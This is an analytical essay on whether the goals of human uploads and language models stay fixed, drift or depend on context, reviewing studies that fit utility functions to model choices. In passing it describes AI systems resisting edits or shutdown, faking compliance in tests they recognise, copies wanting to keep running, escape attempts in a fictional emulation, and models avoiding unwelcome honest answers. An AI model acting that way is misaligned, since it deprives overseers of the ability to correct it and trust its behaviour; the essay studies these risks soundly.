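Suppose an upload adds its drives' scores, each with a starting weight of 1. Every subjective year, the weight on its work drive rises or falls at random by 0.1. These changes partly cancel, but the weight's typical distance from 1 still grows with the square root of time. A second upload has the same random changes, but its weight also moves back towards 1 by a tenth of the gap each year. The table shows the typical distance of each upload's work weight from 1.

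| Subjective years | Without a pull | With a pull |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 1.73 | 0.23 |

Researchers would have difficulty telling these uploads apart in a three-year study. After three centuries, the upload without a pull could easily have a weight above 1.5, and would then choose the paper over the friend. Its weight could even become negative, so that it avoided work. The other upload's weight would rarely exceed 1.5.

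Nobody knows which model is closer to a human mind, or whether either is close. In living people, a pull might come from bodily needs or from friends who notice when someone has changed. An upload might have neither if it had no body and its friends had also been changing for centuries.

Restoring an earlier state would provide an artificial pull. If the upload that drifts freely went back to its original state every ten years, the typical distance would never exceed 0.32. But it would lose ten years of memories each time, unless engineers could restore only its drives. Restoration would also bring back an upload's original conflicts, such as the voting upload's cycle, so it can make motives last without making them consistent.

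It also matters who decides when to restore. An upload whose values had changed might prefer the new ones and decide against restoring. Its earlier self could arrange an automatic restoration, but the later self might try to prevent it.

### Testing edits and turning drives up

An upload that wanted to keep its values could test each edit on a copy first. This should make the upload more stable, because it would know more about an edit before accepting it. But the safeguard would be weaker if the upload tried many edits.

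Suppose an upload tests 1,000 edits, of which only ten are improvements by its present values. All ten improvements pass the test, but so do 5 per cent of the others. About 60 edits therefore pass, and roughly 50 of them are not improvements. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would reduce those 50 to two or three.

Testing an edit on a copy can also create a second mind with different values. A copy that has spent a month with a stronger work drive has had experiences that the original hasn't, and it may want to keep running. If the original rejects the edit but lets the copy continue, there will be two uploads with different motives, although neither has betrayed its current values.

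Turning a drive up briefly can also have lasting effects. Suppose an upload with equal weights has a deadline on Friday and doubles the weight of its work drive until then, so it writes every evening. On Friday it is supposed to turn the drive back down. But it would then go back to seeing the friend, which is worse by its current standard, so it has a reason to leave the drive turned up.

A human upload that temporarily adjusted itself might still keep a promise to itself to reverse the change, just as someone who works late all week can usually still look forward to the weekend. It could also use a timer that it couldn't change. Without some such safeguard, the temporary adjustment could become a stable state that the earlier self never intended.

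### Selection by employers

An upload might have little control over any of this if somebody else owned the computer it ran on. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) tries to forecast an economy in which emulated people do most of the work. Since software is cheap to copy, he expects employers to make huge numbers of copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. His forecast relies on economic reasoning and on assumptions about the technology and the market.

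Selection could change what uploads typically want without changing any individual upload's motives. Suppose 1 in 100 uploads has an unusually strong work drive, and the ratio of these uploads to the others rises by 50 per cent in each round of copying. They would make up 57 per cent of the population after 12 rounds and 97 per cent after 20.

Employers would probably select for reliability too, since a worker whose goals changed every month would be hard to manage. That would favour stable motives, but not necessarily a single utility function. A conscientious upload with circular preferences about how to spend its evenings would cause its employer few problems. Employers might also want different motives for different jobs, and so keep several kinds of copy.

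### Emma

Employers or developers could edit an emulation's motives as well as select among copies. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, explore this through the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds in the 2080s from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is not an upload of any one person, but a company could try the same methods on an upload.

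OpenMind secretly places Emma in simulated situations that set her values against the interests of humanity. Sometimes she believes she has escaped into the real world and has a chance to copy herself or change her goals. Whenever she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Some adjustments make her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them.

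Once Emma behaves well in ordinary circumstances, OpenMind exposes her to exclusion, betrayal and bereavement. At first these experiences can still change her goals, so the company adjusts her further until they mostly no longer do. By then she holds her values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. As a precaution, OpenMind also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them.

Bradley and Saad use the story, which they don't present as a prediction, to argue that making such a being safe could involve serious wrongs against her, including brainwashing. The story also shows that values can be very stable without being reflectively stable, since Emma avoids examining hers and OpenMind controls the editing.

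To find out whether Emma's values were reflectively stable, someone would have to remove the aversion from a copy of her and let it think freely. Even if the copy approved of its values, Emma might not have chosen them before the editing, because OpenMind also shaped the standards the copy used to judge them. Some copies would start from different values, since the company in the story makes special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

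### Would the changes ever stop?

Participants in an online forum debate have disagreed about where changes like these would lead. One imagined AI systems that faithfully serve human wants in a world with the technology to rewrite those wants. Most people might support each change at the time, but after many changes, society could have values that the people at the start would completely reject. Alternatively, people might settle permanently on some arbitrary set of values.

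A critic replied that this confuses two kinds of change. New information should often change what people want as a means to something else, but a rational agent would not abandon its final goals just because it learned a new fact. The critic concluded that advanced AI should fix humanity's final goals early. The first participant was unsure that people could separate their final goals from their other desires, since evolution gave them many desires without marking which ones were means to others.

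The experiments on choice partly support this doubt. When participants in the Osnabrück study changed their answers, they may have found a better way to pursue the same goals, or they may have started to care more about certainty, and it isn't obvious how they could tell which. An upload that tried to freeze its final goals while still this uncertain might freeze the wrong ones.

The first participant was less worried about a future in which groups spread across the stars and changed in different directions, because any particular value would be likely to survive somewhere. Copying an upload could protect its values in a similar way. If each of 100 copies had only a 5 per cent chance of still caring about friendship after a thousand years, the chance that at least one still did would be over 99 per cent. But that calculation assumes the copies change independently. If one company edited them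 all in the same way, or kept only those that worked hardest, they might all lose the value.

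## What this implies for modelling the goals of advanced AI

Developers train today's AI systems, and nobody has made one by scanning a brain. Forecasts about AI still draw on what people are like, because people are the only generally intelligent minds anyone has studied for long.

### The argument from human minds

Much writing on AI safety assumes that an advanced AI will have a single, fixed outermost goal that governs all its reasoning and planning. In 2022 nostalgebraist asked why anyone should assume this when humans are generally intelligent without such a goal. A woman can work single-mindedly to finish a paper by Friday, then decide on Saturday that she has been neglecting her friends. She doesn't seem to need a further goal that stays fixed all week and determines when she switches.

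If people lack a fixed outermost goal, general intelligence doesn't require one. But trained or self-improving systems might have one anyway. Birds fly without propellers, but it would have been wrong to infer from them that aircraft would too. In his werewolf argument, for instance, Bensinger accepts that a mind can start without a fixed goal but predicts that it will end up with one.

How well the human case carries over depends on how trained systems differ from uploads:

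- Bodily needs: an upload inherits drives that take turns, such as hunger and tiredness. A language model has no body, so it lacks one common cause of shifting priorities.
- Training: developers can reward a system for a high score on an explicit measure. The system need not adopt the score as its goal, just as evolution favoured people who had many children without making most people want as many as possible.
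- Variety of tasks: a language model learns from an enormous range of text and then from many unrelated tasks. It could do well by learning a separate habit for each.
- Memory: each conversation with a model usually starts from the same stored parameters, so its values can't drift from one conversation to the next as an upload's could.
- Access: developers already retrain their models routinely, and AI systems help to write the code. Editing an upload's motives would require neuroscience that nobody has yet.

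An AI's lack of a body and its explicit training score make a single goal more likely than it would be in an upload, but the variety of its training tasks makes one less likely. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for doubt in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A language model generates text one step at a time, and only a vanishingly small share of all systems that work step by step optimise one fixed quantity. The researchers expect that making a model do so will take considerable effort. However, systems that can translate Chinese are also a tiny share of all possible systems, and training finds them. Developers who want agents that can pursue a project for weeks have a reason to make the effort.

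### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of AI systems directly. The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred, answering only "A" or "B".

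The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse 84 per cent of the time. The test is whether utilities fitted to some pairs predict the choices in others.

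Utility functions fitted to language models' choices predicted those choices more accurately for more capable models. In a later version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for random answers. Circular preferences also became rarer in more capable models. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes.

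The researchers also trained a simple linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity of some of the models. It did little better than chance for a small Llama model, but for a large one it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. So the large model's activity contains information about its preferences, though the model may not use that information to choose. Hayden and Niv raise the same doubt about value signals in the brain.

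Mazeika and colleagues conclude that AI models have developed value systems, and that some of their values are disturbing. To compare how models value lives in different countries, they fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people in each country. GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. On such a curve, saving 20 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000. This is odd as a way to value lives, but it would be natural as a reaction to news, which depends roughly on how striking the number is.

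Even if these utilities are real, they may not be stable over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the smaller sum immediately, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o would plan to wait and then change its mind, as the upload with hyperbolic discounting would.

They also asked models to rate possible futures in which one of their current preferences was reversed. Larger models tended to rate a reversal lower when the original preference was stronger. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. In a separate experiment, they retrained a small Llama model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The model had no means of resisting,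 so the experiment shows only that an outsider can change measured utilities quite easily.

### How much the answers depend on the question

One critic reran part of the study with the released code but changed the wording. The original questions compared, for example, saving 600 Christians with saving 500 Muslims. The new version added that whoever the model didn't save would die. With this change, the number of Christian lives that GPT-4o's answers treated as equal to one atheist's life fell from 5.9 to 1.4, and the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life fell from 6.2 to 1.7. The groups stayed in the same order, but predictions of the new answers based on the original ratios would have been badly wrong.

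The research team replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities should differ somewhat. It also accepted that the models don't contain a single utility function, and reported that the exchange rates came much closer to one for one when a model could reason before answering.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle in every comparison.

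There are at least three explanations for that answer. GPT-4o may be indifferent, with a slight leaning that appears only when it must choose. Its preferences may be incomplete, which a question with only two permitted answers can't reveal. Or training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal whatever it would otherwise choose, since Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny having such preferences if asked directly. Adding one more life to either side would help distinguish the first two explanations, as the free coffee did for the upload.

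Even minor changes affected the answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions and reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". The reversal often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between people from different countries. In another test, the models rated job applicants' cover letters, and their cultural leanings depended on whether they were playing a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach.

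### Choices with consequences

All these experiments measure only stated preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead made 20 models, the most capable of which was GPT-5.4, start the tasks they chose. The models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, between questions to answer, or between pieces of professional work.

The models chose the shorter version more often for dull tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would dislike. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would choose that question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference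 cycles.

Nearly all the models strongly preferred what Wang and colleagues call leisure questions to questions from users of the website Quora. The researchers created the leisure questions by letting models write whatever they liked, then having a language model work out questions that would lead to similar answers. Since the models also preferred well-written questions, part of this preference may have been for the way language models write. Several models also had a large position bias, favouring either the first or the second option. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but an AI at work would still have the bias.

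A person who chooses a task then has to sit through it. It is unclear whether anything similar is true of a language model. Wang and colleagues avoid the question by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another.

A more demanding test is whether a model does better work when the reward is an outcome it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or enacting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had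 ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

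The margin of error for the first comparison runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent that would mean no effect. A preferred outcome might have had a small effect, but a much smaller one than telling the model to try hard.

Perhaps the models didn't take the sponsor seriously, but the prospect of a harmful outcome made their work worse, so they didn't ignore the stakes altogether. Or they may have been reacting to harmful wording that training had taught them to avoid, without weighing any consequences. The models may also have valued the outcomes in the first comparison almost equally, as GPT-4o's neutral answers would suggest for lives in different countries. A person with only a slight preference between two charities wouldn't write a better essay for one of them either. Under any of these explanations, a utility function that predicts a model's answers very well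 can be a poor guide to what the model will work to achieve.

### Do failures look like a wrong goal or a mess?

If an AI had a fixed but unintended goal, its failures should be consistent. Hägele and colleagues tested for this by splitting a model's error into bias² + variance. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ across repeated attempts at the same task. They define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error.

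For programming tasks, error was measured by recording which automatic tests the model's code passed. Incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose one model always fails the same two tests out of ten. Its average error is 0.2, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A second model fails each test at random a fifth of the time. Its average error is also 0.2, but 0.04 comes from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its incoherence is 80 per cent.

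The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because when a model answered the same science question many times, its longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

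Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that greater size helped them learn the target more than it helped them pursue it reliably.

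A model's incoherence can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent even though both kinds of error have shrunk. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, as the researchers confirmed with o4-mini, but an agent can't average an email it has already sent with other attempts.

It is also unclear how much wrong answers reveal about goals. A quiz contestant who guesses differently each time may want to win every time. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks trained and tested goals close to the intended ones, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Their results are therefore evidence for erratic failures on long tasks, but weaker evidence about what happens when a capable system has learned a bad goal well.

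The fall in circular preferences and the rise in incoherence are compatible. A model might give one-letter answers to thousands of questions as if from a single ranking and still act inconsistently during a task with hundreds of steps. Similarly, a person can have firm opinions about which career is best and still work aimlessly all day.

### What each description predicts

An AI's motives could resemble a single utility function, a committee, or a collection of habits and concerns that different contexts bring out. These descriptions can lead to the same predictions for most everyday choices but different predictions in other situations.

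| | One utility function | Committee | Context-dependent motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by developers | Resists edits to its goal, unless the goal favours accepting them | With vetoes, resists any edit that one member scores as a loss | Resists in some settings and cooperates in others |
| Bargaining | Uses the same exchange rates everywhere | Accepts packages that offer every member something | Agrees to terms in one setting that it may ignore in another |
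| New situations | Finds new ways to pursue the same ends | Keeps its current plan if the members disagree | Acts as it would in whichever familiar setting seems most similar |
| Evidence in favour | Trade-offs and effort that stay the same across wordings, roles and tasks | Choices that depend on the starting option and don't change with a small bonus | Choices that are consistent within a setting but differ between settings |

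The first row assumes the AI understands what an edit would do. A committee without vetoes might accept an edit that merely filled a gap in its preferences.

So far, the measurements fit context-dependent motives best. Within one kind of question, a single utility function predicts capable models' answers very well. But changing the wording, the permitted answers or the role changes the rates at which models trade one good for another, and preferences measured in one setting have little effect on effort in another. The view of motives as a committee has been tested less, because most experiments force a choice and so hide the gaps in preferences that would distinguish it.

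Researchers could test all three by giving one system the same trade-off in several forms. For example, a survey, a conversation and a real booking could each require a scheduling assistant to choose between a cheaper flight and one that arrives earlier. If it valued an hour at $40 each time, one utility function would describe it well. If it valued an hour at $40 in the survey but $5 during booking, the survey would be a poor guide to its behaviour. If it always kept whichever flight it had already reserved, even after the other became $10 cheaper, a committee would be a better description.

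Safety tests also need care for different reasons under each description. An AI with context-dependent motives could honestly accept shutdown in a conversation and then work around it during a long programming task. An AI with one harmful goal might accept shutdown in the test to avoid being retrained. Testing in many settings would help with the first problem, but it would help with the second only if the AI couldn't recognise the tests.

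AI systems' exchange rates may not always vary across settings as much as they do today. In *ricraz's shortform*, the forum writer ricraz complains that people who describe motives as shards are so keen to reject the rational maximiser that they ignore the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. For example, ordinary concern for other people's welfare can grow into a part of the mind that reasons like a strict utilitarian and applies one principle everywhere. If AI systems systematise their values in this way, their exchange rates should become more alike across settings as they get more capable or have longer to think. Reasoning reportedly brings GPT-4o's exchange rates closer to one for one, which is weak evidence for this, although reasoning could also have that effect by making the model more likely to give the answers it was trained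 to give.

### Uploads as a source of goals

Another approach would be to take an AI's goals from a person. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than the original person would be far more capable but would start with the same motives, so greater ability doesn't have to bring alien goals. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes using an approximation to an upload as a route to an aligned AI.

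The quality of the approximation matters most in unfamiliar situations. Like the one-goal upload that had no value for choirs, an AI trained to imitate a person's recorded behaviour could match her in every situation on record and differ from her in the first situation no human has faced. People would most want to rely on the AI in such situations. Zhou and Ackerman's results also suggest that an imitation might report the person's values accurately without trying to act on them. This would matter less if the imitation only advised a separate planning system, although that system might have a reason to influence the imitation's answers, as Armstrong warns.

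The alignment writer Roger Dearnaley objects that even a perfect upload's motives would not be aligned with other people's interests, because human motives are not. Suppose a woman gives a stranger's welfare a tenth of the weight she gives her own, and could steal something that would raise her welfare by 1 point and lower the stranger's by 5. By her own standard, the theft is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. She ordinarily wouldn't steal it, because she also expects a penalty from the law or her neighbours that would lower her welfare by 2 points on average. An upload of her that controlled the police would have the same values but would steal it.

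Her past behaviour would give little warning, because she has always faced the penalty. A defender of uploads could reply that many people care about strangers far more than this, and that we know much more about how people go wrong than about how a new kind of AI might. We could also choose the person carefully. But nobody has observed how a person behaves with a thousand copies of herself and no one able to stop her, so even a long record of kindness would come from very different circumstances.

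Dearnaley's objection is much weaker if the upload has limited power. An upload that advises a government, and can be overruled or switched off by other people, faces the same kinds of restraint as a human adviser. Developers could also consult uploads of many people, so that no one person's selfishness decided the outcome. The developers would then have the same difficulties combining the uploads' preferences that a single upload has combining its own drives.
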